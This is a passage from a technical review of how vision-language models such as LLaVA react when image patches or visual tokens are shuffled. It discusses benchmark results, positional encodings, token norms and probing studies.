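After a 14 by 14 shuffle, even most patches without a seam are different. A cell usually moves by a distance that isn't a multiple of 14 pixels, so the encoder's grid divides its contents in different places than before. Accuracy can therefore dip at 14 by 14 and recover at 24 by 24, even though the finer shuffle removes more layout.

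An 8 by 8 shuffle keeps about 70 per cent of neighbouring patches together (last column), so a model could rely heavily on short-range layout and still show only a small loss on that grid.

Alignment also complicates the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides its filters across the whole picture, so they cross the false edges on every grid, whereas a transformer with aligned cells never has a false edge inside a patch. This could explain part of DeiT's advantage. Naseer and colleagues checked for a similar bias in experiments that blacked out squares instead of moving them. Transformers were more robust to the masks when the size of the squares was a multiple of the patch size. When the masks were shifted off the patch grid, most models performed much as before, but the largest, ViT-L, lost a significant amount of accuracy.

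### Shuffled pictures in vision-language models

It helps to know how much a model's answers depend on the image before testing the effect of shuffling its patches. *Directed-Tokens* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2025) replaced the images in two benchmarks with a black square. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 66.8 to 64.1 per cent on the illustrated questions of ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 35.3 to 32.4 per cent on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects. Since removing the whole image lowered the scores by less than 3 points, shuffling has little room to lower them further, and a small drop on these benchmarks is almost no evidence about whether patch order matters.

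Lee and colleagues compared shuffling before the encoder with shuffling after the projector, and their results belong with the discussion of post-projector shuffling. More recently, in *SDCD*, Xia, Wang and Li (2026) asked models whether a named object was in each of 1,000 images, first showing the original and then a shuffled copy. They recorded the scores, or logits, that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" just before answering.

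Shuffling the patches made the models worse at detecting objects that were in the picture and more inclined to report objects that weren't. When an object was present, the score for "Yes" dropped sharply after the shuffle and came close to the score for "No". When the object was absent, the "Yes" score rose and, on average, overtook the "No" score.

Xia and colleagues attribute this to a "bag-of-patches" encoder, which adds up local textures and mostly ignores their arrangement. They also report that a ViT classifier and CLIP's image encoder keep much of their accuracy on shuffled images. But a strict bag-of-patches encoder would produce the same output before and after a shuffle, so the sharp drop for real objects shows that arrangement contributes to recognition in these models. The rise for absent objects fits the bag-of-patches account better, because a furry texture may count as evidence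 of a cat when there are no whole shapes to rule one out.

They put the effect to use in a decoding method that runs the model on both pictures and subtracts some of the shuffled picture's scores:

$$\text{final scores} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{scores}_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\text{scores}_{\text{shuffled}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. An answer that stays strong without the layout is penalised. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, this raised LLaVA-1.5 from 82.93 to 85.90 per cent in the setting with randomly chosen absent objects. An older method that uses a noisy picture in place of the shuffled one reached 84.87, so about two thirds of the gain didn't require destroying the layout.

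The difference was much larger in free descriptions. The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 55.6 to 18.6 per cent with the shuffled picture and rose slightly, to 57.0, with the noisy one. A combined score for correct and complete object mentions fell slightly with the shuffle, from 72.2 to 70.7. The shuffled picture clearly brings out a tendency to invent objects, but these results don't settle whether the model uses layout to answer spatial questions.

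### Training a model to recover the order

Truong and colleagues shuffled each image's 576 patches and trained a model with LLaVA-1.5's design to identify the permutation used. There are 576! possible orders, far too many to choose among, so the model chose from a fixed list of 10,000.

The model makes this choice using an extra learned token, called a directed token, at the end of the sequence, where it can attend to both the image and the text. A linear layer turns the token's final vector into a prediction. The model scored 74.3 per cent on ScienceQA with the token at the end and 70.9 per cent with it at the beginning.

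The full method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 66.8 to 74.3 on ScienceQA and from 58.2 to 63.2 on TextVQA, which has questions about text in images. However, the method also trains the model to restore scrambled sentences and adds a loss that increases attention between the image and the response. Using only the image-order task, and only in pre-training, gave 69.2 on ScienceQA and 60.3 on TextVQA. On ScienceQA, the sentence task alone reached 69.0 and the attention loss alone reached 69.9. When pre-training included both ordering tasks, adding image shuffling to fine-tuning raised the ScienceQA score from 71.0 to 72.3. Learning to order patches seems to help, but by much less than the full method does.

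Truong and colleagues show reconstructed pictures but don't report how accurately the model recovers the patch order, so the benchmark scores have to serve as indirect evidence. The model also chooses from a fixed list of 10,000 permutations, which is easier than reassembling the image. If these permutations resemble random ones, knowing where one patch came from leaves about 17 candidates, and knowing where two came from usually leaves one. The model could therefore succeed by placing a few distinctive patches, such as a corner of sky and a piece of floor. In the paper's examples, changing the caption also changed the reconstruction.

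Even a perfect score would show only that a model can learn to work out the original order from the patches and the text. A test-time shuffle measures something different, because an ordinary LLaVA's training never required it to learn this.

### Lost layout and damaged recognition

A drop in accuracy after the patches are shuffled doesn't by itself show that the model was using the layout. Suppose a model can tell whether a mug is to the left of a laptop until the patches are shuffled. The shuffle also breaks up the image of the laptop, and a model that can't find the laptop can't place it relative to anything. The shuffled image doesn't even have a correct answer, yet the model is still scored against the answer for the original. Accuracy would therefore fall to chance whether the model failed to recognize the objects or reasoned perfectly about space.

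Xia and colleagues show that this problem is real, because the models did worse even though the question wasn't about position. They describe the shuffled picture as a "perfect control variable" that keeps the evidence in each patch and removes only the structure. That holds for the pixels if the cells align with the patches, but the encoder wasn't trained on such pictures. It may produce embeddings that the language model can't interpret, and some of the lost accuracy would then come from the unfamiliar input.

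A large loss in accuracy is therefore harder to interpret than a small one. If accuracy barely changes after a fine, aligned shuffle but falls much further with a black image, the model can answer those questions without the arrangement of patches. Asking both where objects are and which objects are present in the same shuffled images makes a large loss easier to interpret. If accuracy falls much more on the position questions, poorer object recognition alone is a less likely explanation, though spatial questions may also be more fragile because they require finding two objects.

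Naseer and colleagues tested the effect of moving an image without rearranging its patches. They shrank each ImageNet picture to 128 pixels and put it in a corner of a black 224-pixel square. The picture covers 8 by 8 patches in any corner, so moving it to another corner changes every patch's position code but not the picture's contents or internal arrangement. DeiT-S, a small version of DeiT, scored between 62.6 and 63.1 per cent in all four corners. The particular codes made almost no difference, which suggests that when shuffling does hurt DeiT, it does so by breaking the relations between patches.

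*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) applies the same idea to vision-language models. It puts a picture in a 3 by 3 grid with eight unrelated ones, asks the model whether any of the nine matches a caption, and repeats the question with the picture in each of the other positions. All nine pictures remain recognisable, so a change in the answer can't come from broken objects. The test covers 10,000 image-caption pairs. It measures whether recognition depends on a picture's position, so a model could pass it perfectly without being able to tell which picture is to the left of which.

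## Shuffling visual tokens after the projector

Shuffling visual tokens after the projector avoids breaking up objects, the main problem with shuffling the image itself. The encoder processes the original image, so each embedding is one that the language model could receive in normal use, and only the order is unusual. The reported effects range from none to the loss of almost half a model's correct answers, depending on the model and the benchmark.

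### Procedure

The experimenter randomly reorders the projected visual tokens and inserts them where the original sequence would have gone, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. On average, a random permutation of the 576 tokens leaves one token in its original slot, and the mean displacement across all tokens is about 192 slots.

The encoder has to run only once per image, which reduces the compute needed to try many permutations. Recording which answers change is useful alongside overall accuracy. If a shuffle corrects fifty wrong answers and makes fifty right answers wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the order clearly affected the model.

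Some models insert special vectors among the visual tokens, for example to mark the end of a row. These should stay in place, because moving them would change more than the order of the image content.

### Three LLaVA models on ten benchmarks

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in October 2024 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and two later models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. The later models were trained on more data, including charts and diagrams, which LLaVA-1.5's instruction data lacked.

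To check what individual tokens contribute, they first divided LLaVA-1.5's tokens into groups of neighbours and gave the language model only one group at a time. Scores varied between groups, and groups from the centre of the image were more informative than those from the edges. They concluded that each token holds information about its own part of the picture. If so, you would expect the order of the tokens to matter.

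The table gives each model's score before and after the shuffle. Scores are percentages or points out of 100, except for MME, which sums points from many yes-or-no tasks and has a maximum of 2,800.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 34.67 → 36.00 | 36.67 → 37.33 | 60.67 → 59.33 |
| Q-Bench | 59.73 → 59.60 | 63.55 → 62.54 | 77.26 → 76.99 |
| MME | 1850.07 → 1874.60 | 1874.42 → 1890.19 | 1982.5 → 1964.3 |
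| MMStar | 34.20 → 33.33 | 37.80 → 36.87 | 59.87 → 54.93 |
| MM-Vet | 31.50 → 30.40 | 43.50 → 43.40 | 57.80 → 47.60 |
| LLaVA-W | 67.50 → 66.20 | 75.50 → 75.80 | 87.40 → 82.30 |
| MathVista | 24.70 → 21.20 | 32.00 → 21.70 | 61.80 → 53.50 |
| ScienceQA, illustrated | 65.59 → 65.44 | 62.12 → 62.12 | 94.00 → 89.24 |
| ChartQA | 16.92 → 14.08 | 66.06 → 34.55 | 93.52 → 58.26 |
| AI2D | 53.34 → 52.69 | 64.02 → 64.02 | 81.25 → 75.58 |

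Lee and colleagues report average drops of 0.59 for LLaVA-1.5, 2.71 for LLaVA-NeXT and 9.40 for LLaVA-OneVision. They describe the change for the two older models as within 2 per cent and call them permutation invariant. They attribute this to the language model handling the image globally, even though it processes tokens one after another. They suggest that this may result from training, where the error signal comes mainly from the answer text.

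The averages hide the most important result, the large drops on two benchmarks. On ChartQA, which asks about charts, LLaVA-NeXT fell by 31.51 points, nearly half its score, and LLaVA-OneVision fell by 35.26. LLaVA-NeXT also lost 10.30 points on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures. Drops this large mean that neither model is permutation invariant, although LLaVA-NeXT tolerates the shuffle on the other eight benchmarks.

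The averages also have arithmetic problems. Those for LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision mix percentages with MME's raw points, so LLaVA-NeXT's gain of 15.78 MME points cancels about half of its loss on ChartQA. Without MME, the mean drops are about 1.0, 4.8 and 8.4 points for the three models. The same method would give a rise of about 1.5 across LLaVA-1.5's ten rows, but the published average is 0.59, and the paper's introduction gives 0.19. The individual rows are therefore better evidence than the averages.

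LLaVA-NeXT has exactly the same score before and after the shuffle on AI2D and on ScienceQA, two multiple-choice benchmarks with thousands of questions. Gains and losses may have cancelled exactly, but the scores would also match if the shuffle hadn't been switched on for those runs. Lee and colleagues mention running five experiments but don't report the spread between them, so it is hard to tell which differences of a point or less are real.

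They point out that LLaVA-OneVision, which lost the most on average, has 729 visual tokens, only about a quarter more than LLaVA-1.5. The number of tokens therefore seems unlikely to explain a loss several times larger. The models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data. LLaVA-OneVision answers many more questions correctly before shuffling, so its accuracy can fall further.

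### The same models with shuffled images

Lee and colleagues also cut the images themselves into grids of 2, 4, 8 and 14 cells per side and shuffled the cells before the encoder. They tested this on four of the ten benchmarks and plotted the results as curves. LLaVA-OneVision was sensitive to the shuffle on MathVista and AI2D. The two older models were not, and their losses on MathVista were minimal.

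| Benchmark | Token shuffle: LLaVA-1.5 | Token shuffle: LLaVA-NeXT | Token shuffle: LLaVA-OneVision | Image shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | −3.50 | −10.30 | −8.30 | OneVision sensitive, losses minimal in the other two |
| AI2D | −0.65 | 0.00 | −5.67 | OneVision sensitive, the other two not |

The other two benchmarks were MMVP, which tests basic perception, and MM-Vet, whose open-ended questions each require several skills. On MMVP, Lee and colleagues expected LLaVA-OneVision to tolerate the shuffle, as image classifiers do on ImageNet photographs. They attribute the model's sensitivity to shuffling on MathVista and AI2D to charts, diagrams and screenshots, where the position of a number or label determines what it means.

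For LLaVA-OneVision, the results of both image and token shuffling indicate that diagrams and mathematical figures depend on arrangement. For LLaVA-NeXT, shuffling the tokens lowered its MathVista score by 10.30 points, but shuffling the image lowered it very little. This is surprising because shuffling the image disturbs the encoder as well as the order of the tokens.

One possible reason is that even the largest grid, 14 by 14, leaves 196 fairly big cells intact, whereas a token shuffle separates every token from its neighbours. A short number that spans two or three tokens may therefore stay intact in the image shuffle but not in the token shuffle. (The 14 by 14 grid also cuts through LLaVA-1.5's patches, which complicates the comparison.) Another possibility is the conflict described earlier between the layout in the embeddings and the new token order. LLaVA-NeXT also encodes large images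 in several tiles, and a shuffle across the whole sequence would mix tokens from different tiles. The published results don't separate these possibilities.

The image shuffle was not tested on ChartQA, where the token shuffle lowered scores the most. The most useful missing comparison would be to shuffle ChartQA images in cells the size of one patch. If scores fell about as much as they did after the token shuffle, the drop would probably come from the new order of the tokens rather than from anything the encoder does.

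### LLaVA-1.5 with shuffled or compressed tokens

Separate experiments from March 2025 covered only LLaVA-1.5 and used benchmarks with more everyday photographs. Shuffling the model's visual tokens lowered accuracy from 78.2 to 77.35 per cent on VQAv2, a large set of general questions about photographs, and from 61.36 to 58.62 per cent on GQA, whose questions combine objects, attributes and relations. On CV-Bench 2D, which tests spatial relations and counting, accuracy fell from 56.59 to 56.26 per cent.

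The largest loss, 2.74 points on GQA, is unlikely to be noise because the benchmark has more than ten thousand questions. CV-Bench 2D has about 1,400, so its loss of 0.33 points is roughly five questions. The result is therefore least certain for the most spatial of the three benchmarks. The smallest loss is surprising for a test of spatial relations, but LLaVA-1.5 is not very good at those questions even with its tokens in order.

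The researchers also compressed the 576 visual tokens into fewer, down to a single one. Using one token lowered scores by at most 8.5 points on the benchmarks they used. A single visual token has no order, so the remaining accuracy must come from that token's content and from what the language model can guess from the question.

This result reflects the benchmarks as much as the model. If one vector is enough to answer most of the questions, the order of 576 vectors can't matter much for those questions. Order may still be essential for others, such as those that require reading the fourth row of a table.

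Later work on the same question added a benchmark of synthetic images of coloured shapes, with questions about absolute or relative positions. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on it reportedly falls sharply when its visual tokens are shuffled. If so, the model does use token order, and shuffling lowers its accuracy only slightly on VQAv2 and CV-Bench 2D because those benchmarks rarely require it.

That work also introduced two more direct measures. A position sensitivity index measures how much the model relies on token order, and a second probe measures how much it depends on RoPE's rotations. These are useful because a shuffle can considerably alter the model's internal computation without changing which of its answers are correct, which leaves the benchmark score the same.

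### A bag of tokens

The simplest explanation for a small loss is that the language model treats the visual tokens as an unordered bag, attending to those with relevant content regardless of their position in the sequence.

If these models were strictly invariant to the order of visual tokens, shuffling would not lower their scores on any benchmark. LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision score lower on ChartQA, which rules out strict invariance for both, and LLaVA-1.5's losses on GQA are also evidence against it. The architecture gives no reason to expect strict invariance either. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) proposes that the causal mask makes an image token's contribution depend on its position.

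It is still possible that the model uses order little for most questions and a lot for some. Questions about charts are good candidates for the second group. To answer a question about the tallest bar, a model has to match the bar to a label that may be several patches away and spread over a few tokens. If the pieces of "1,450" arrive in a random order, the language model may have trouble reconstructing the number. Order may matter less for recognising a dog in a photograph, since almost any token from the dog may be enough.

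Neither version implies that the model ignores where things are in the image. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Cui (2026) improved spatial reasoning by strengthening the encoder's spatial information across all image tokens, so the tokens can contain a good deal of layout information even without their order.

### Large token norms

A more mechanical explanation is that visual tokens have much larger norms (vector lengths) than text tokens, which weakens the effect of RoPE, so the language model hardly uses the position IDs of its visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the norms of visual tokens are roughly 10 to 100 times those of text tokens.

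Suppose first that a token's query and key grow in proportion to the token's magnitude. A question token's score with a visual token would then be far larger than its score with another text token, and the visual tokens would receive nearly all the attention. Because the model also needs to attend to the text, it learns during training to lower the scores of visual tokens. In most layers of models like LLaVA, visual tokens do receive less than a fifth of the attention.

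The next step is about how attention responds to position. Write $s_j$ for the score of token $j$, $\alpha_j$ for its attention weight after the softmax, and $\phi$ for an angle that RoPE controls. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial \phi} = \alpha_j\left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \phi} - \sum_k \alpha_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \phi}\right).$$

Because of the factor $\alpha_j$ in front, a token's weight changes only slightly with the angle if that weight is small. If visual tokens have small weights, RoPE has little influence on them, and shuffling their positions should make little difference.

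LLaVA's language model normalises each vector before it computes queries and keys, so multiplying a token by 50 leaves its first-layer query and key unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalisation. This argument is therefore wrong to assume that they grow with the token.

The derivative also measures the absolute change in a weight, but what matters for finding something in a picture may be the relative weights of different visual tokens. From the definition of the softmax,

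$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = e^{s_i - s_j}.$$

If a rotation raises $s_i$ by 0.7, the weight of token $i$ roughly doubles relative to that of token $j$, whether the image receives 10 or 80 per cent of the attention. Small weights limit how much visual information reaches the question's tokens, but they don't prevent the model from giving one visual token more weight than another because of its position. The argument would be stronger if training shrank all the visual scores by a common factor, since this would also shrink the differences between them, whereas subtracting a constant would not.

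*The Unseen Bias* (2025) gives a different account of the same large norms. Each layer adds an update to a token's vector. An update of length 1 turns a vector of length 50 by at most about one degree, but the same update at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees. Visual tokens with large norms therefore change slowly from layer to layer, which the paper calls "representational inertia".

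Inertia could explain some of the tolerance to shuffling even if RoPE is not weak. The causal order matters only through the information visual tokens pass to one another, so it matters less if those tokens barely change. But inertia does not explain why the changed position IDs would not affect the question's tokens, because those tokens have ordinary norms and attend to the image directly.

Retraining a model with smaller visual tokens gives some evidence about the norm explanation. The paper that proposed the RoPE argument retrained LLaVA-1.5 with its original recipe, but rescaled the visual tokens to match the text tokens in norm. It also trained a version that added features from the encoder's intermediate layers.

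| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | Rescaled tokens | Rescaled tokens and intermediate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes, overall | 56.63 | 59.30 | 64.80 |
| Synthetic shapes, relative position by colour | 37.00 | 42.40 | 47.20 |
| Synthetic shapes, relative position by shape | 34.40 | 32.80 | 40.80 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59 | 59.91 | 58.69 |
| GQA | 61.46 | 62.04 | 62.52 |
| VQAv2 | 78.20 | 78.76 | 79.17 |
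| POPE | 87.30 | 87.30 | 87.70 |

Rescaling helped most on spatial questions, as the explanation predicts, and did not change results on POPE's questions about whether objects are present. But the gains were modest, and performance on relative position by shape got slightly worse. Most of the improvement on the synthetic images came with the intermediate features, which are a different source of spatial information. The researchers suggest that these features reduce the model's need for position signals in the language model.

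Higher accuracy also doesn't show that a model makes more use of token order. A direct test is to shuffle the visual tokens in both the original and rescaled models and compare how much accuracy each loses. If large norms suppress position, the rescaled model should lose more. The researchers report that their interventions restored sensitivity to position, which fits their claim better than the benchmark gains do.

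*The Unseen Bias* reports that inserting a single normalisation layer after LLaVA-1.5's projector improved results on many image benchmarks and on text-only tests. A text-only test has no visual tokens, so better handling of their positions can't explain that gain. Matching the norms seems to help training more generally, which may account for some of the improvement on spatial questions.

### Questions that don't need the order

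Answering many benchmark questions requires the image but not the order of its tokens. For example, a few tokens from the cat may be enough to answer "Is there a cat in the picture?"

Sun, Walter and Zhou (2026) found that removing a substantial share of the image tokens lowered scores only slightly on a widely used benchmark for hallucinated objects. According to Lan's *Seeing without Looking* (2026), they dropped up to three quarters of the tokens at random just before the language model. The models included LLaVA-1.5, Gemma-3 and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. With three quarters of the tokens removed, an object that covered 64 patches would still have about 16 tokens. If the model can still answer correctly, it will probably also do so after a shuffle that keeps all 64.

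Other questions hardly need the image. Lee and colleagues had one model caption each image in MMVP and MathVista, and another draw a new image from the caption. The redrawn charts and graphs were distorted and lacked the original numbers. The table compares the results with those of the token shuffle.

| Model | MMVP: original | MMVP: shuffled | MMVP: redrawn | MathVista: original | MathVista: shuffled | MathVista: redrawn |
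|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 20.7 | 24.7 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 36.7 | 37.3 | 16.7 | 32.0 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60.7 | 59.3 | 37.3 | 61.8 | 53.5 | 37.0 |

On MMVP, redrawing the picture lowered scores by 14 to 23 points, but shuffling the tokens changed them by less than 1.5 points. The models clearly used the original images, even with the tokens in almost any order. This is the best evidence in these experiments for real tolerance to shuffling, because the scores had room to fall.

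On MathVista, by contrast, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 1.8 points lower when the numbers it needed were missing from the picture. Many of its correct answers to the redrawn pictures were "1", often to questions about the smallest value in a chart. If an answer doesn't depend on the picture, shuffling the visual tokens won't change it.

LLaVA-NeXT scored 6 points lower with shuffled tokens from the right image than with ordered tokens from a wrong image. So at least some of its loss on MathVista seems to come from the input being unusual, in addition to any information the shuffle removed.

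### Scores with little room to fall

A model that already scores close to chance can't lose much accuracy when its visual tokens are shuffled. MMVP has 150 pairs of two-choice questions and gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. LLaVA-1.5's score of 34.67 is less than 10 points above that, and its gain of 1.33 after the shuffle corresponds to two pairs. Its MMStar score of 34.20 is similarly close to chance, which is also about 25 per cent because each question has four options.

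The margin matters more than the raw loss when comparing models. If $a$ is the original accuracy, $a'$ the accuracy after the shuffle and $b$ the accuracy without useful visual information, the share of the model's visual advantage that the shuffle removes is

$$\frac{a - a'}{a - b}.$$

With the redrawn pictures as an approximate baseline, LLaVA-OneVision lost 8.3 points of its 24.8-point margin on MathVista, or about a third, and 1.3 points of its 23.3-point margin on MMVP, or about 6 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 lost 3.5 points on MathVista, nearly 200 per cent of its 1.8-point margin, which indicates only that the margin is too small for this test.

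The baseline $b$ differs between benchmarks, so chance accuracy isn't always a good choice for it. On ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5 does nearly as well with a black square as with the picture, so its loss of 0.15 points after the token shuffle tells us almost nothing about whether it uses token order. On ChartQA, guessing rarely works because the answers are open-ended, but LLaVA-1.5 gets only 16.92 per cent right even before the shuffle. It may lack the chart-reading ability that the other two models lost when their tokens were shuffled.

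This may account for much of the difference between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. On MMStar, MM-Vet, MathVista, ChartQA and AI2D, LLaVA-OneVision scores much higher than LLaVA-1.5 before shuffling and loses more after it. LLaVA-1.5's losses were small enough to make it look invariant to order, partly because it is weak on the benchmarks where order matters.

### Random order during training

The tests described so far shuffled the tokens of models trained on ordered ones. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) used a new random order at every forward pass, apparently during training too, since it reports results from five seeds for each ordering. A model trained this way has had a chance to adapt to shuffled tokens, so unfamiliar input is a less likely cause of any drop in performance.

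The model answers questions about rooms, finds objects from descriptions and writes captions for them. It starts from LLaVA-Video, a 7-billion-parameter video model, and takes visual tokens in one of two forms. The video form uses all 6,272 patch tokens from 32 views of a room. The point form keeps 4,096 of them, sampled to cover the room and the camera positions evenly.

The scores below are percentages of those of an earlier model, Video-3D LLM, averaged over several metrics. A score of 100 means equal performance.

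| Tokens and order | Overall | Finding objects | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, patch order | 101.1 | 102.8 | 98.8 | 100.3 |
| Video, random order | 97.0 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Points, grouped by object | 100.5 | 101.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Points, patch order | 98.9 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Points, order left by the sampling | 95.3 | 97.5 | 89.2 | 96.4 |
| Points, random order | 94.3 | 97.5 | 84.9 | 96.2 |

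Compared with patch order, random order lowered the overall score by 4.1 points for video tokens and 4.6 for point tokens. The video loss is much larger than the variation between seeds, which was 0.56 with patch order and 0.70 with random order. The largest loss, 11.7 points for captions with point tokens, is less precise because the random-order results varied by 8.36 points between seeds.

These losses occurred even though every token already includes a code for its three-dimensional location in the room. In principle, the language model could work out the layout from those codes alone. *Pts3D-LLM* concludes that the language model uses its own sequence positions and needs a structured sequence for stable results.

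The loss may also come from the language model's earlier training. The model had already learned to use ordered video tokens, and one epoch of training on the room data may not have been enough for it to adapt to unordered ones. A model trained on unordered tokens from the start might lose less. *Pts3D-LLM* raises a similar concern about its comparison of point and video tokens, since earlier training on video may favour the video tokens.

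The best order for point tokens was by detected object, with those groups placed after the tokens for the rest of the room. This order raised the caption score by 3.4 points over patch order. It also gives the language model information about which tokens an object detector put together.

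## Why a shuffled embedding still carries its original position

Shuffling the tokens after the projector changes their order but not their embeddings, so each token keeps any layout information the encoder gave it. If the language model can use this information, it may correctly answer that the mug is left of the laptop regardless of token order.

### Added position vectors

The first layer of an encoder like LLaVA's receives $\mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{e}_i$, the patch embedding plus its learned position vector. Leaving out normalisation and the constant divisor, the attention score between patches $i$ and $j$ is

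$$(\mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{e}_i)\,M\,(\mathbf{c}_j + \mathbf{e}_j)^\top = \mathbf{c}_i M \mathbf{c}_j^\top + \mathbf{c}_i M \mathbf{e}_j^\top + \mathbf{e}_i M \mathbf{c}_j^\top + \mathbf{e}_i M \mathbf{e}_j^\top,$$

where $M$ combines the learned query and key matrices. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, use this expansion to separate content from position. The first term compares only the contents of the two patches. The last depends only on their places, so the encoder can learn to make vertical neighbours attend to each other whatever they contain.

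The scores determine the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the layer adds a weighted average of values to each patch's vector:

$$\mathbf{z}_i' = \mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{e}_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(\mathbf{c}_j + \mathbf{e}_j)\,W_V .$$

The layer adds to the patch's old vector instead of replacing it, so the patch's own position vector is still in the sum. The added part contains the contents and position vectors of other patches. If patch 247 gives 30 per cent of its attention to patch 271, directly below it, then its new vector includes some of what patch 271 looks like and some of patch 271's position vector. Later layers repeat this with vectors that are already mixed.

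The learned position vectors also reflect the two-dimensional layout of the image. *Reading Images Like Texts* plotted LLaVA-1.5's vectors in two dimensions and found distinct rows and columns. The one-dimensional table had no such grid at the start, so the model learned it during training.

### Rotary codes

With a rotary code, position enters only through the attention weights. *Reading Images Like Texts* works this out for an image with just two patches, A and B, where queries and keys have four numbers each. The derivation leaves out the softmax. Patch A's output is then a sum of two values, $\mathbf{v}_A$ and $\mathbf{v}_B$. The coefficient of $\mathbf{v}_A$ is the same in every arrangement, because A is always at distance zero from itself. If A is $m$ columns to the left of B, the coefficient of $\mathbf{v}_B$ is

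$$u + a\cos(m\theta) + b\sin(m\theta),$$

and if A is $m$ columns to the right, it is

$$u + a\cos(m\theta) - b\sin(m\theta).$$

Here $a = q_1k_1 + q_2k_2$ and $b = q_2k_1 - q_1k_2$, where $q_1, q_2$ are the first two numbers of A's query and $k_1, k_2$ are the first two numbers of B's key. The other two numbers of each respond to vertical offsets, and $u$ is their contribution. The amount of B in A's embedding therefore depends on which side B is on.

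The softmax keeps this difference. Suppose A's score with itself is 0, and its score with B is 0.5 when A is on the left and −0.5 when A is on the right. B's value then makes up 62 per cent of the average in the first case and 38 per cent in the second.

One layer gives only a faint signal, and the slowest rotations contribute almost nothing because their sines at offsets of −50 and 50 differ by about 0.01. When *Reading Images Like Texts* enlarged the slower angles without retraining, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 53.16 to 58.25 per cent on one set of photographs from What'sUp, a benchmark of household objects in controlled arrangements. The 7-billion-parameter version improved less, from 87.84 to 88.97 per cent.

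### A uniform image

In a plain white image, every patch has the same content embedding $\mathbf{c}$. If the encoder adds a position vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ to each patch, patch $i$ enters the first layer as $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e}_i$, so patches that look identical still have different embeddings.

With a purely rotary code, all patches enter as the same vector and have the same value $\mathbf{v}$. The rotations may make the attention weights uneven, but

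$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}\sum_j \alpha_{ij} = \mathbf{v},$$

because any weighted average of identical values is that value. The rest of the layer applies the same function to each vector, so the outputs are identical too, and the next layer starts from the same situation. The language model receives many copies of one vector. Shuffling them changes nothing at all, whereas shuffling a white image's tokens from LLaVA moves vectors that still differ by place.

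In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer this as a possible explanation for an odd result. They inserted a second image after the question, then made the model choose an answer by attending only to that image's tokens and a short cue. The tokens could help only if they had picked up information from the original image and the question. White and yellow images raised accuracy by at most 2.2 points in three Qwen2.5-VL models, whose encoder has only a rotary code, but by 31.7 to 35.8 points in Gemma-3-12B and two MiniCPM models, whose encoders add position vectors. An image of random noise, in which the patches differ, also raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL, by 21.1 to 33.4 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the tokens themselves, so the explanation fits the results but is untested.

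Patches in an ordinary photograph differ, so an encoder with rotary position embeddings can record a patch's position by mixing information between them. This records where the patch is relative to other things in the picture, while a position vector added to the patch also encodes its absolute position.

### The same pixels in different places

If an embedding depended only on the pixels in its patch, moving those pixels to another part of the grid wouldn't change it. Shi and colleagues tested this by taking two overlapping crops of the same image and comparing the embeddings of the shared region by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For CLIP, the similarity was 0.676 at the smallest offset between the crops and 0.671 at three times that offset. For DINOv3, which uses rotary position embeddings, it fell from 0.926 to 0.656 over the same range.

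They attribute the differences to mismatched position codes, since the pixels are identical. But each crop also has a strip that the other lacks, and attention spreads information from that strip across the image. With a purely rotary code, the offsets between patches in the shared region don't change, so DINOv3's drop probably comes from the surroundings. The cause matters little for a post-projector shuffle, because either way the embedding contains information from outside its own pixels, and this information moves with the token.

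Shi and colleagues' second test isolates the code better. They matched patches between the two photographs of a stereo pair, which show one scene from slightly different viewpoints. The average matching error was 21.4 with no shuffle, 66.8 when they shuffled CLIP's position vectors differently in the two photographs, and 19.2 when they used the same shuffle for both.

CLIP's position vectors therefore seem to work largely as labels, and two patches match if their labels match. In the shared-shuffle condition, DINO and SigLIP2, two differently trained encoders that add position vectors, had the same error, 8.35. You would expect this if both matched each patch to the same place in the other photograph. A shared shuffle didn't help DINOv3, whose error was 60.4 with it and 60.5 with different shuffles. Its rotations don't add a matchable label to the vector.

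### Linear probes on visual tokens

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors. If it succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain that property in an easily readable form. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, trained probes on visual tokens taken immediately after the projector, before the language model's slots or position IDs could affect them. Their simplest images had three coloured squares in a row or column, and the probe predicted whether a token came from the first, second or third square. After training on 90 images, it was almost perfectly accurate on 30 new ones.

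They then applied the probe to the background. When the squares were arranged horizontally, it labelled the empty space above and below each square with that square's position, such as "left", which produced vertical strips across the image. Information about the order of the squares was available far outside them.

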